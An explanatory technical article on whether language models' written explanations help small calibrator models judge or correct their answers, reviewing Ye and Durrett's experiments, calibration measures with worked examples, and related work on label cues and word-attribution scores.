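# Do a language model's written explanations help a calibrator correct its predictions?

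## The question and the measures needed to answer it

When a large language model answers a question, a user can ask it to add an explanation, a few sentences in support of the answer. Since 2022 researchers have tested whether a second, much smaller model, called a calibrator, can use the explanation to judge whether the answer is right. Even bad explanations can help the calibrator if they mostly accompany wrong answers, because a bad explanation then suggests that the answer is wrong.

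*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) gives an example. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, was given four short passages. One credits the artwork for the single "Crestfallen" to Yelena Yemchuk, and another describes Yemchuk as a Ukrainian photographer. The other two are distractors about a Croatian and a French photographer. Asked for the nationality of the photographer who did the artwork, the model answered "Croatian" and explained that Yemchuk did the artwork and is a Croatian photographer. A reader who didn't know the right answer could still catch the error, because no passage calls Yemchuk Croatian. Ye and Durrett found that misstatements like this usually came with wrong answers in their question-answering data, and they built a calibrator based on this pattern.

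### What a calibrator takes in and gives out

The simplest calibrators don't use explanations. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) ran a trained question-answering model on questions with known answers, marked each of its answers right or wrong, and trained a classifier to predict the marks. The classifier's inputs were seven numbers: the length of the passage, the length of the answer, and the five highest probabilities that the model gave to candidate answers. Its output was the probability that the answer was right. A calibrator that uses explanations has at least one more input, computed from the explanation's text. In Ye and Durrett's version, that input is a single score for how many of the explanation's words also occur in the passage.

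The calibrator corrects the main model's predictions after they are made. Only the calibrator is trained, and the main model's parameters stay unchanged. This matters because many users can reach a model only through a paid interface and cannot retrain it. Other methods, such as the one in *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), instead train the main model to report its own confidence.

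Asking the main model for an explanation can change its answers before any calibrator uses them. A fair test of whether the explanation helps therefore compares two calibrators on the same answers, one with the explanation and one without.

The meaning of "help" depends on how the calibrator is used. A calibrator can change the model's answer. On one dataset, Ye and Durrett checked the model's top five candidate answers in order and chose the first whose explanation matched the passage. On another, a three-label task, their calibrator reweighted the label probabilities, so a different label could become the most probable.

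A calibrator can also be used for selective answering, in which the system answers only when the calibrator's score is above a set threshold. While keeping 80% of its answers correct, Kamath and colleagues' system could answer 56% of questions using their calibrator and 48% using the model's own probabilities.

The calibrator can also attach a more accurate probability to an answer without changing the answer. If a clinic sends a doctor every answer rated less than 90% likely to be right, it needs answers rated 90% to be right about 90% of the time.

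A calibrator can raise accuracy over all questions only by changing answers. Withholding some answers raises accuracy on the remaining questions but leaves the others unanswered. Improving the probability assigned to an answer doesn't correct the answer itself.

### Four measures, worked on ten answers

Calibration and ranking are two properties of a confidence score that are easy to confuse. The clinic needs a calibrated score, one whose values match how often the answers are right. In the example from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), about 80 out of 100 answers with confidence 0.8 should be right. Selective answering needs a score that ranks well, which means that right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones.

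The table below shows a made-up example of ten answers, six of them right, in order of the model's confidence. The last column shows each confidence after doubling it and subtracting 1.1.

| Answer | Confidence | Outcome | Rescaled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | right | 0.88 |
| B | 0.97 | wrong | 0.84 |
| C | 0.95 | right | 0.80 |
| D | 0.93 | right | 0.76 |
| E | 0.91 | right | 0.72 |
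| F | 0.85 | right | 0.60 |
| G | 0.80 | wrong | 0.50 |
| H | 0.75 | right | 0.40 |
| I | 0.70 | wrong | 0.30 |
| J | 0.65 | wrong | 0.20 |

**Coverage-accuracy area** is the average of the accuracies on the most confident answer, the top two, and so on up to all ten. Here those accuracies are 1/1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6, 5/7, 6/8, 6/9 and 6/10, which average 0.73. A perfect ranking, with all six right answers on top, would reach only 0.89, because accuracy on all ten would still be 0.6. A gain in the area can therefore come from a better ranking or from the model getting more answers right.

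Ye and Durrett call this measure AUC, for area under the curve, but other papers use that name for different measures. Kamath and colleagues use it for the area under a curve of errors against coverage, where lower is better, and *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) uses it for the next measure.

**AUROC** is the fraction of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. The six right and four wrong answers here form 24 pairs. One right answer (A) has higher confidence than wrong answer B, five have higher confidence than G, and all six have higher confidence than each of I and J, so the AUROC is (1 + 5 + 6 + 6)/24 = 0.75. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average. A perfect ranking gives 1 whatever the model's accuracy, which is not true of the coverage-accuracy area.

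**Expected calibration error** is computed by grouping answers with similar confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. If A to E form one group and F to J the other, the first has average confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.8, a gap of 0.15, and the second has average confidence 0.75 and accuracy 0.4, a gap of 0.35. The groups are the same size, so the error is 0.25.

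The **Brier score** is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The squared difference is 0.0001 for A and 0.94 for B, which is more than a third of the total. The average is 0.26, and lower is better. The expected score is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right, so it rewards both calibration and ranking.

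The next table applies all four to the raw confidences and to three alternatives.

| Confidence used | Coverage-accuracy area | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Rescaled | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.60 for every answer | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Rescaled, with B lowered to 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Rescaling removes the calibration error completely but doesn't change either ranking measure, because it keeps the ten answers in the same order of confidence. A system that withholds its five least confident answers therefore withholds the same five before and after rescaling.

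Giving every answer a confidence of 0.60, the average accuracy, also yields zero calibration error, but it doesn't help identify the wrong answers. (With every confidence tied, the order is arbitrary, so the coverage-accuracy area is 0.60 on average.) Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) raise this objection to expected calibration error in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* and prefer the Brier score for that reason. But the constant also gets a better Brier score than the raw confidences, 0.24 compared with 0.26, because the raw confidences are so overconfident, even though only the raw confidences carry information about which answers are wrong.

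In the last row, suppose a calibrator has read the explanation for B, found a misstatement in it and cut the confidence to 0.10. Ranking and Brier score both improve greatly. Calibration error rises from 0 to 0.17, because the five answers now ranked highest are all correct but their average confidence is only 0.75. If a study reported only calibration error, this correction would appear to have made the predictions worse.

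The error of zero depends on how the answers are grouped. If the rescaled confidences are split into five groups of two instead of two groups of five, the error is 0.24. Ten answers are far too few to estimate the error, but it depends on the grouping in larger samples too, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that researchers rarely justify their choice of grouping.

Accuracy over all ten questions is 60% in every row. To raise it, the calibrator would have to replace B's answer with another candidate that is correct.

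### Calibrators that use probabilities alone

The classical calibrators work like the rescaling rule, but use a curve instead of a straight line. Platt scaling takes the model's raw score z for an answer, before it is converted into a probability, and outputs σ(az + b), where σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the formula to held-out labelled examples gives the constants a and b.

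Temperature scaling handles questions with several options and has one constant, the temperature T. It divides each option's raw score by T before the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities summing to one. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence in its top option. The top option stays the same, so accuracy cannot change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear rescaling of the scores has this property.

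Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling, which fits a single constant, to reduce the calibration error of a 100-category image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method that multiplies the scores by a table of fitted numbers, raised the same classifier's error to 25.5%. With 100 categories the table has 10,000 entries, and the held-out set was too small to estimate them reliably. Any calibrator that reads text carries the same risk, because it has far more to fit than one or two constants.

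These methods cannot move answer B below answer C, because any rule that turns higher confidence into higher confidence keeps them in the same order, however well it is fitted. *EpiCaR* (2026) accordingly describes AUROC as unaffected by changes of temperature, which is true when the score is one number per answer. There is a small exception with three or more options, because temperature scaling keeps the options of each question in order but can change how the questions rank by their top probability. Suppose the model gives the options of one question probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0, and those of another 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. The second question has the more confident answer. At a temperature of 2, the top probabilities become 0.62 and 0.55, so the first question now has the more confident answer. A small change in ranking after temperature scaling is therefore not evidence that the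 calibrator has learned anything new about the answers.

Ye and Durrett's calibrator extends this family by one input, the explanation's score v. The probability-only version computes softmax(Wp + b), where p is the list of the model's probabilities and W and b are fitted constants. Theirs computes softmax(W[p; v] + b), where [p; v] is the list p with v added. Unlike temperature scaling, both versions can change the top label and so can raise accuracy. The probability-only version is therefore the right baseline, because any gain that a calibrator with explanations makes over the uncalibrated model may come partly or entirely from the probabilities.

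### Two orders of writing

A model can write its explanation before or after its answer. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) used both orders. It collected human explanations for a task in which a system must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one design, a network chose the label and then wrote an explanation for it. In the other, one network wrote an explanation and a second network chose the label from that explanation alone.

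Today the same language model usually makes the prediction and writes the explanation, and the worked examples in the prompt set the order. One of Ye and Durrett's examples asks who hangs out with a student. In explain-then-predict form, the reply gives the reason first, that Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with her, and then the answer, Mary. In predict-then-explain form, the reply is "Mary, because Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle." Chain of thought is explain-then-predict. A reasoning trace is a long chain of thought that models trained to reason write before their final answer.

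In explain-then-predict, the model writes the explanation before the answer, so the explanation can make the answer better or worse, and the answer's probability already reflects it. In predict-then-explain, the model answers first, so the explanation cannot change the answer. The calibrator runs after the model has produced both, so it can use explanations from either method.

### Four properties of an explanation

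**Factuality** is an explanation's agreement with the text the model received. The Yemchuk explanation is not factual, because the word in the passage is "Ukrainian", not "Croatian". The answer "Croatian" still follows from the explanation, since it would be correct if Yemchuk were Croatian.

**Consistency** means that a human reader would judge that the answer follows from the explanation. Another of Ye and Durrett's questions asks who was older, George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson. InstructGPT wrote that Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Johnson in 1808, and then answered Atzerodt. Both dates match the passage, but the answer contradicts them because they make Johnson older.

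**Validity** means that each step of a reasoning trace is a correct inference. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a model that was asked whether a violin mute, a small weight on the bridge, moves a certain resonance frequency up or down. The model correctly answered "down", but it argued from a decrease in amplitude, which is a different quantity. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass. A calibrator that checks steps would raise a false alarm in cases like this one.

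In arithmetic, a program can check the steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic word problems for which the correct quantities at each step were known exactly. In one trace, the model added 7 to the wrong quantity but still reached the correct final answer, because the right and wrong quantities were both zero.

**Faithfulness** is whether an explanation reports what led the model to its answer. Suppose the right option came first in every worked example in a prompt, and a model picks the first option for that reason but justifies it with a factual, consistent and valid argument. That explanation is unfaithful because it leaves out the real reason. Models also sometimes rely on a mistaken step and report it accurately, which makes the explanation faithful but flawed. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) suggests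 testing faithfulness by changing a step in the reasoning trace that should matter and checking whether the answer changes with it. If the answer seldom changes, the trace is weak evidence of how the model reached it.

That test does not apply to the Yemchuk explanation, which InstructGPT wrote after answering "Croatian". The model may have picked the word up from the passage about the Croatian photographer, but the explanation does not show whether it did. A calibrator can still use the explanation's misstatement if misstatements and wrong answers occur together often enough. Labelled examples can show whether they do, even if no one knows why the model answered as it did.

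## The 2022 experiments with written explanations

Ye and Durrett tested four language models, all now obsolete: OPT-175B from Meta, and GPT-3, InstructGPT and text-davinci-002 from OpenAI. They measured whether explanations in the prompt made the models more accurate, and checked the explanations the models wrote. They built calibrators only for InstructGPT.

### The datasets and the prompts

SYNTH is a set of computer-generated puzzles. In one of them, Mary hangs out with Danielle, James hangs out with Thomas, Christopher agrees with Kevin and Tiffany agrees with Matthew. Danielle and Kevin are students, and Thomas and Matthew are plumbers. The question is who hangs out with a student. Every verb and every profession occurs twice, so no single sentence is enough to answer it. A model must combine two of the eight sentences to get the answer, Mary. A correct explanation consists of those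 two sentences, so a program can check it exactly.

ADVHOTPOT uses real questions that need facts from two paragraphs. One asks for the birth year of the journalist who established the Australian Associated Press. One paragraph names Keith Murdoch, and another gives his birth year as 1885. Two decoy paragraphs copy the sentence about Murdoch but change the name and the year. To make the test set hard, Ye and Durrett ran a model without explanations on 1,000 questions, then drew 125 that it had answered correctly and 125 that it had not. A calibrator therefore had far more wrong answers to find than it would in ordinary use.

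E-SNLI is a dataset by Camburu and colleagues in which a model reads a premise and decides whether a hypothesis is true, false or neither.

Ye and Durrett used 250 test items for each dataset to limit the cost of the paid interface. The prompts held roughly as many worked examples as would fit: 16 for SYNTH, 6 for ADVHOTPOT and 32 for E-SNLI. Results vary with the choice of examples, so they repeated the accuracy measurements with five random sets and averaged them.

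Ye (2023), in *Effective Use of Explanations in Few-Shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, a talk on this and later work, gave the accuracies for all four models, in per cent:

| Dataset | Prompt | OPT-175B | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | No explanation | 40.5 | 49.5 | 54.8 | 72.0 |
| SYNTH | Explain-then-predict | 29.6 | 47.1 | 58.5 | 86.9 |
| SYNTH | Predict-then-explain | 40.2 | 51.3 | 53.6 | 81.1 |
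| ADVHOTPOT | No explanation | 49.7 | 49.1 | 53.2 | 77.7 |
| ADVHOTPOT | Explain-then-predict | 52.6 | 54.1 | 58.2 | 82.4 |
| ADVHOTPOT | Predict-then-explain | 43.3 | 48.7 | 51.5 | 77.2 |
| E-SNLI | No explanation | 44.0 | 43.3 | 56.8 | 69.1 |
| E-SNLI | Explain-then-predict | 39.3 | 40.4 | 41.8 | 75.6 |
| E-SNLI | Predict-then-explain | 43.4 | 48.7 | 59.4 | 69.4 |

For the three weaker models, explanations helped in some settings and hurt in others. InstructGPT lost 15 points on E-SNLI when it explained before answering and gained less than 3 when it explained after. Only text-davinci-002 gained on all three datasets when it explained first, by 5 to 15 points. Adding the phrase "Let's think step by step" to the worked explanations did not significantly improve GPT-3's or InstructGPT's results.

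### Factual explanations and right answers

A program rated the SYNTH explanations for factuality and consistency, and Ye and Durrett rated the others by hand. They did not rate factuality on E-SNLI, because explanations there often appeal to common knowledge that the premise can neither confirm nor contradict. The next table gives their InstructGPT results as percentages, each from a single set of prompt examples. Agreement is the share of items on which a right answer came with a factual explanation or a wrong answer came with a nonfactual one.

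| Setting | Accuracy | Factuality | Consistency | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, predict-then-explain | 54.8 | 51.6 | 95.2 | 89.6 |
| SYNTH, explain-then-predict | 58.4 | 72.8 | 64.8 | 66.5 |
| ADVHOTPOT, explain-then-predict | 62.0 | 79.6 | 91.2 | 80.0 |
| E-SNLI, predict-then-explain | 62.0 | not rated | 98.8 | not rated |

Agreement mixes two kinds of error, explanations that look fine beside a wrong answer and explanations that look bad beside a right one. The counts behind the percentages separate them. On ADVHOTPOT, 155 of the 250 answers were right, 199 explanations were factual, and the two agreed on 200 items. If x answers were both right and factual, then 155 − x were right and nonfactual, 199 − x were wrong and factual, and these must add up to the 50 disagreements. So x is 152. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

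| Setting | Right, factual | Right, nonfactual | Wrong, factual | Wrong, nonfactual | Right if factual | Right if nonfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, predict-then-explain | 120 | 17 | 9 | 104 | 93% | 14% |
| SYNTH, explain-then-predict | 122 | 24 | 60 | 44 | 67% | 35% |
| ADVHOTPOT, explain-then-predict | 152 | 3 | 47 | 48 | 76% | 6% |

(No whole number out of 250 gives an agreement of 66.5%, so the middle row is the nearest fit.)

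On ADVHOTPOT, an answer with a nonfactual explanation was almost always wrong. But only 48 of the 95 wrong answers had such an explanation, so even a perfect factuality check would have missed about half the errors. Ye and Durrett rated both the factuality of the explanations and the correctness of the answers, and a rater who knows that an answer is wrong may look harder for a misstatement in its explanation. They agreed well on the 100 items they both rated, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.84 for correctness and 0.85 for factuality, but they could still have shared this bias.

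Consistency was less useful. On E-SNLI, only 3 of the 250 explanations were inconsistent, but roughly 95 answers were wrong, so at least about 92 wrong answers had explanations that supported them. On ADVHOTPOT, inconsistency accompanied errors, but Ye and Durrett found it a poorer indicator than factuality.

### Why the order of two sentences mattered on SYNTH

The signal on SYNTH was strong when InstructGPT answered first and weak when it explained first. An example from Ye's talk suggests why. The question was who helps a farmer. According to the passage, Jessica is a farmer, Angela helps Jessica, Kelly is a chef and Christopher helps Kelly. The model wrote that Jessica is a farmer and Christopher helps Kelly, and concluded that the answer was Christopher. The explanation is factual, since both statements are in the passage, but they concern different people and so don't support the answer.

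Ye and Durrett's program counted a SYNTH explanation as factual if both of its sentences appeared word for word in the passage. To count as consistent, an explanation had to use the verb and the profession from the question, link its two sentences through the same person, and end at the name given as the answer. An explanation that passes both tests amounts to a proof of the answer. One that passes only the factuality test can be two true but unconnected sentences. Explain-then-predict produced many of these, and its consistency rate was 64.8%, compared with 95.2% for predict-then-explain.

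Ye and Durrett also reversed the two sentences, so that a worked example read "Mary hangs out with Danielle and Danielle is a student" instead of starting with Danielle. With this order, explain-then-predict gave consistent explanations 97.6% of the time, and agreement between factuality and correctness rose from 66.5% to 97.2%. This is likely because a model that has just written "Danielle" tends to keep writing about Danielle. If it has picked the wrong person, it has to misstate that person's profession to make the explanation fit, which a factuality check can detect.

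Average accuracy fell from 58.5% to 50.6%, so the wording that made explanations most informative about errors also led to more errors. A calibrator built on one style of explanation may therefore do much worse on another, even with the same model and questions.

Ye and Durrett reported the link between nonfactual explanations and wrong answers on SYNTH for all four models. With the reversed wording, text-davinci-002 wrote 51 nonfactual explanations when it explained first and 35 when it answered first, and all 86 came with wrong answers.

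### Rejecting nonfactual candidates

On SYNTH, Ye and Durrett used the factuality check without training anything. They chose the first of InstructGPT's top five answers that had a factual explanation, which raised the accuracy of predict-then-explain from 52.4% to 74.8%. In an earlier version of the paper, where the explanations had the reversed wording, the same rule raised accuracy from 54.8% to 84.2%.

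Ye and Durrett print examples of the kind of mistake the rule corrected. In one, the question was who answers a pilot. InstructGPT replied "Sarah, because Amy is a pilot and Sarah answers Amy", but Amy is an engineer. Each puzzle has two people who do what the question describes, but to different people. In these mistakes, the model named the wrong one and misstated the profession of the person on the receiving end. Its accuracy of just over 50% is about what choosing between the two at random would give. When the check rejects one, the other is often the model's next candidate.

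All of this gain comes from the explanations, because the rule uses the probabilities only to order the candidates, as the uncalibrated model does. The result has little practical use, because a program that can look up whether Amy is a pilot and whether Sarah answers Amy could as easily find who answers a pilot without a language model. RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, also reaches nearly 100% on SYNTH after training on about 500 examples. The experiment shows how much a nearly perfect factuality check can help when a correct alternative is usually among the candidates. Ye and Durrett present it as a motivating example, since no such check existed for ordinary text.

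### Scoring an explanation by word overlap

For the other two datasets they replaced the exact check with a count of shared words. Each ADVHOTPOT explanation has two sentences. The score of a sentence E against a paragraph P is the share of the sentence's words that also occur in the paragraph, |E ∩ P| / |E|. The sentence keeps its highest score over the four paragraphs, and the explanation gets the lower of its two sentence scores:

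v = min over sentences E of (max over paragraphs P of |E ∩ P| / |E|)

Taking the minimum lets one unsupported sentence lower the score. Comparing with one paragraph at a time also matters. The second sentence of the Yemchuk explanation calls Yelena Yemchuk a Croatian photographer. "Croatian" appears in the paragraph about a different photographer, so a comparison with all four paragraphs at once would find every word and give the sentence a score of 1.00. Yemchuk's own paragraph contains "Yelena", "Yemchuk", "is" and "photographer" but not "Croatian", which is four words out of five, or 0.80.

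The drop is small. The explanation's first sentence, that the artwork for "Crestfallen" "is done by" Yemchuk, scores about 0.86 because the word "done" is not in the passage. If the model had written "Ukrainian", the whole explanation would have scored 0.86 instead of 0.80. A harmless paraphrase lowers the score nearly as much as the misstatement that made the answer wrong. The score also ignores word order, so a sentence that swaps who did what to whom scores just as high. Ye and Durrett call word overlap a weak signal and suggest that a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another should do better. They avoided such models because they wanted a method that needs little data.

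The ADVHOTPOT decoys suit this score unusually well. A model misled by a decoy takes a detail from the decoy's paragraph and attaches it to the right person, which puts words from two paragraphs into one sentence. Other errors, such as giving two correct dates but drawing the wrong conclusion about who is older, do not affect the overlap.

On E-SNLI, the score is the share of the explanation's words that occur in the premise. Ye and Durrett concede that factuality has no clear meaning for these explanations, and two of their own examples show that a sound explanation can score lower than a false one. In the first, the premise describes a person in black bowling, and the hypothesis is that the person is a girl. The right label is "neither", and the human-written explanation is that not every person is a girl. Only "person" and "a" occur in the premise, so the explanation scores 2/6, or 0.33.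 In the second, the premise describes two construction workers talking in a truck, and the hypothesis is that two people are outside a truck. InstructGPT called the hypothesis true "because two people are outside a truck". This explanation is false, but it scores 3/6, or 0.50, because "two", "a" and "truck" occur in the premise.

### ADVHOTPOT: a better ranking of the answers

Ye and Durrett had tried this kind of calibrator before with attribution scores, which estimate how much each input word mattered to a prediction. With written explanations, their ADVHOTPOT calibrator has just two inputs, the probability of the predicted answer and the overlap score v. It leaves the answer as it is and changes only the confidence. They measured it by the coverage-accuracy area, here in per cent:

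| Method | No added labels | 32 labels | 64 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 59.6 | | |
| No explanation, most similar examples in the prompt | | | 61.3 |
| Explain-then-predict, uncalibrated | 64.4 | | |
| Explain-then-predict, calibrator with RoBERTa vector | | 65.6 | 66.1 |
| Explain-then-predict, calibrator with explanation score | | 66.0 | 68.8 |
| Predict-then-explain, uncalibrated | 58.4 | | |
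| Predict-then-explain, calibrator with explanation score | | 62.2 | 62.6 |

The area rises by 9.2 points from the first row to the best result. Having the model explain first adds 4.8 points, and it changed the model's answers as well as its probabilities. The calibrator adds the other 4.4. The table has no row for a calibrator that uses only the probability, and it doesn't need one, because such a calibrator would not change the order of the answers and so would not change the area. The 4.4 points therefore come from the explanation score.

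At the 58.2% accuracy of explain-then-predict, ranking the answers in random order would give an area of about 58, and a perfect ranking would give about 90. The raw probabilities achieve a fifth of that possible improvement, and the probabilities with the explanation score achieve a third. Human factuality ratings would do better on their own. If the 199 answers with factual explanations were ranked ahead of the 51 with nonfactual ones, in random order within each group, the area would be about 75 on a prompt with 62% accuracy, which is a little over two fifths of the possible improvement. Word overlap is a crude measure, but it seems to capture a useful part of the information in the human ratings.

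The competing calibrator, by Shujian Zhang and two colleagues, takes as input the probability and a long list of numbers that RoBERTa computes from the text. It did as well as the explanation-based calibrator with 32 labels and 2.7 points worse with 64. Both calibrators' results varied by about 3 points between sets of training examples, so the difference is weak evidence that explanations are the better input. The competing calibrator also had far more constants to fit from the same few labels, the problem Guo and colleagues had with matrix scaling.

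The predict-then-explain rows support the main result, since the score improved the ranking there too, by 4.2 points. But the calibrated area of 62.6 was still below the 64.4 that explain-then-predict reached without a calibrator, so the choice of prompt mattered as much as the calibrator for users of this system.

### E-SNLI: a gain of three points

Because the E-SNLI calibrator can change the answer, Ye and Durrett measured plain accuracy. They varied the number of labelled examples from 32 to 128:

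| Method | 32 labels | 64 labels | 96 labels | 128 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation, uncalibrated | 56.8 | | | |
| No explanation, calibrator on probabilities | 61.9 | 62.4 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| Predict-then-explain, uncalibrated | 59.4 | | | |
| Predict-then-explain, calibrator on probabilities | 64.4 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| Predict-then-explain, calibrator with explanation score | 64.2 | 65.8 | 67.6 | 68.5 |

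The paper's headline result is a gain of about 12 points, from 56.8% to 68.5%. Asking for explanations accounted for 2.6 of these points, and recalibrating the probabilities accounted for another 6.0. The explanation score added the last 3.1, but it added nothing with 32 labels.

Extra labels also help somewhat without a calibrator. When Ye and Durrett filled each question's prompt with the most similar of the 128 labelled examples, accuracy without explanations rose from 56.8% to 58.9%. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on the 128 examples gave 54.9%. Both accuracies are well below those of the calibrators, including the one that uses only probabilities.

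The gain of 3.1 points, or about eight items, is probably real for these questions but uncertain for new ones. An accuracy of 65% measured on 250 items has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 250), or 3.0 points. Because both calibrators answered the same items, a paired comparison can be more precise. The standard error of the gain would be about 2.0 points if exactly one calibrator was right on 25 items, and about 1.4 if on 13, but the paper does not report how many such items there were. Averaging over five sets of examples reduces the noise from the choice of examples, but not the noise from the choice of test items, which all five runs shared. The gain also grows steadily with more labels, as a real effect should, though again on the same 250 items.

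A bigger problem is that the formula, softmax(W[p; v] + b), uses v in the same way whatever the model predicted. With three labels, each has its own weight for v, so a given change in v shifts each label's raw score by a fixed amount. If the three weights are equal, the shifts cancel in the softmax and v has no effect. Otherwise, a low v always favours the same labels.

Suppose the fitted raw scores are 4p + 2(v − 0.5) for "true", 4p for "false" and 4p − 2(v − 0.5) for "neither", where p is the model's probability for that label. These weights are invented, but any others would show the same pattern. The next table applies them to two items and lists the model's probabilities in the order true, false, neither.

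| Model's probabilities | Model's prediction | Calibrated confidence in it, v = 0.8 | Calibrated confidence in it, v = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | true | 85% | 49% |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | neither | 49% | 85% |

The same low overlap score counts against a prediction of "true" and in favor of a prediction of "neither". No choice of weights can make a low score count against the prediction regardless of its label. That would require a term in which v multiplies the probabilities, such as softmax((c + dv)p + b) with c and d positive, so that a low v flattens the distribution. Neither Ye and Durrett's formula nor their appendix has such a term.

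So the three points on E-SNLI must come from some relation between word overlap and the correct label, rather than from a general rule that bad explanations accompany wrong answers. The bowling example suggests that an explanation for "neither" usually has to mention something the premise leaves out, which lowers the overlap. The score also depends on the premise's length, regardless of the explanation's quality, because a longer premise contains more words to match. A run with explanations swapped between items would help to distinguish these effects, but Ye and Durrett's comparisons do not include one.

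The ADVHOTPOT calibrator does not have this problem. It outputs its confidence in the model's one answer, so a low v lowers that confidence whatever the answer is. The ADVHOTPOT result is therefore better evidence that explanations carry information about whether an answer is correct, although the calibrator only improved the ranking of answers and produced no new correct ones.

### Label cues in generated explanations

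Zhou, Zhang and Tan (2023), in *FLamE*, studied how explanations can help predict labels even when the reasoning in them is bad. They also used E-SNLI, along with e-HANS, a similar dataset built from sentence templates. For each item, they had GPT-3 write one explanation for each possible label, as if that label were right. A small RoBERTa classifier then scored the labels using the premise, the hypothesis and one explanation at a time, and chose the label with the highest single score. Both models were trained on 16 examples per label.

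The system was right on 84.3% of E-SNLI items when it used explanations from the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The same kind of classifier without explanations was right on 78.3%. With explanations from a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3, the system scored 77.9%, so the benefit depended on the model that wrote them. Some of the 6-point gain with the largest model may come from averaging, because the full system combined the classifier that read explanations with one that did not. On e-HANS, the best gain over the classifier without explanations was 1.2 points. The largest GPT-3 later scored 85.7% there by answering directly from examples in its prompt, compared with 71.9% for the whole system.

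Zhou and colleagues then rated by hand the explanations for 20 items per condition. When GPT-3 wrote in support of the correct label on E-SNLI, only 45% of its explanations logically supported that label, but 95% had wording typical of it, such as "implies" for "true" or "not know" for "neither". When GPT-3 wrote in support of a wrong label, 75% of its explanations had wording typical of that label. A classifier can learn from this difference, because wording that doesn't fit the assigned label indicates which label GPT-3 leaned towards.

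To test whether such cues drive the predictions, Zhou and colleagues replaced nouns and some verb forms in the explanations with random ones. "The man is smiling, not frowning" became "The sailor is creating, not working", which has nothing to do with the item but keeps the pattern of a contradiction. Only 4.5% of the predictions changed on E-SNLI, and none changed on e-HANS. Using explanations from other items with the same label changed 7.5% of the predictions on E-SNLI and 11.5% on e-HANS. Zhou and colleagues concluded that label cues are the key reason imperfect explanations help.

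The swap could have removed the whole gain in accuracy even though it changed only 7.5% of the predictions. The classifier still had the premise and the hypothesis and would have got most items right without an explanation, and a 6-point difference in accuracy can come from as few as 6% of the predictions. Zhou and colleagues counted the changed predictions but did not report the resulting accuracy. The noun and verb test is more informative because, even if all of the 4.5% of predictions it changed went from right to wrong, accuracy would still be 79.8%. At least a quarter of the gain therefore survived in explanations stripped of their content.

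This finding is consistent with the interpretation that the overlap score in Ye and Durrett's E-SNLI result acts as a label cue, although that score is much cruder than a classifier that uses every word. It also means that a gain from explanations need not come from detecting bad reasoning, because the small classifier may be inferring from the wording which label GPT-3 favors.

### Later work by the same authors

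In the 2023 talk, Ye described later work on improving prompts rather than training calibrators. In one example, rewording the explanation of a single arithmetic problem raised accuracy from 52% to 57%. Ye and Durrett next automated the search for good wordings. They had the model write several new explanations for each worked example and kept the ones that ended in the correct answer. They combined these into many candidate prompts and used a sample of the prompts to vote on the answers to unlabelled questions. To choose a prompt, they first discarded unpromising candidates using an estimate that took less computation, then picked the one that agreed with the votes most often.

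Without any calibration, the stronger model text-davinci-002 reached 86.9% accuracy on SYNTH and 75.6% on E-SNLI when it explained before answering. InstructGPT's best results with the help of its explanations were 74.8% and 68.5%. Ye and Durrett did not build a calibrator for text-davinci-002, so their experiments do not show how much one would have improved its accuracy.

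## The same test with attribution scores

An attribution score estimates how much an input word mattered to the model's answer. In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) trained calibrators on these scores. They also trained a control calibrator on the same facts about the input's words but with no explanation. Their study of written explanations had no such control. This mattered on E-SNLI, where the overlap score depended partly on the length of the premise, which the baseline calibrator was not given.

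### How LIME and SHAP score words

LIME and SHAP, the two methods in the study, need no access to a model's internals. They replace random sets of input words with a mask symbol, run the model on each altered version and record the probability it still gives to its original answer. They then fit a linear formula to the results:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is masked, and the fitted φᵢ is the word's attribution score. Suppose a model gives its answer to "Which river flows through Hamburg?" a probability of 0.90. The probability falls to 0.30 with "Hamburg" masked, 0.85 with "which" masked and 0.25 with both masked. The formula then fits exactly, with a score of 0.60 for "Hamburg", 0.05 for "which" and a constant of 0.25.

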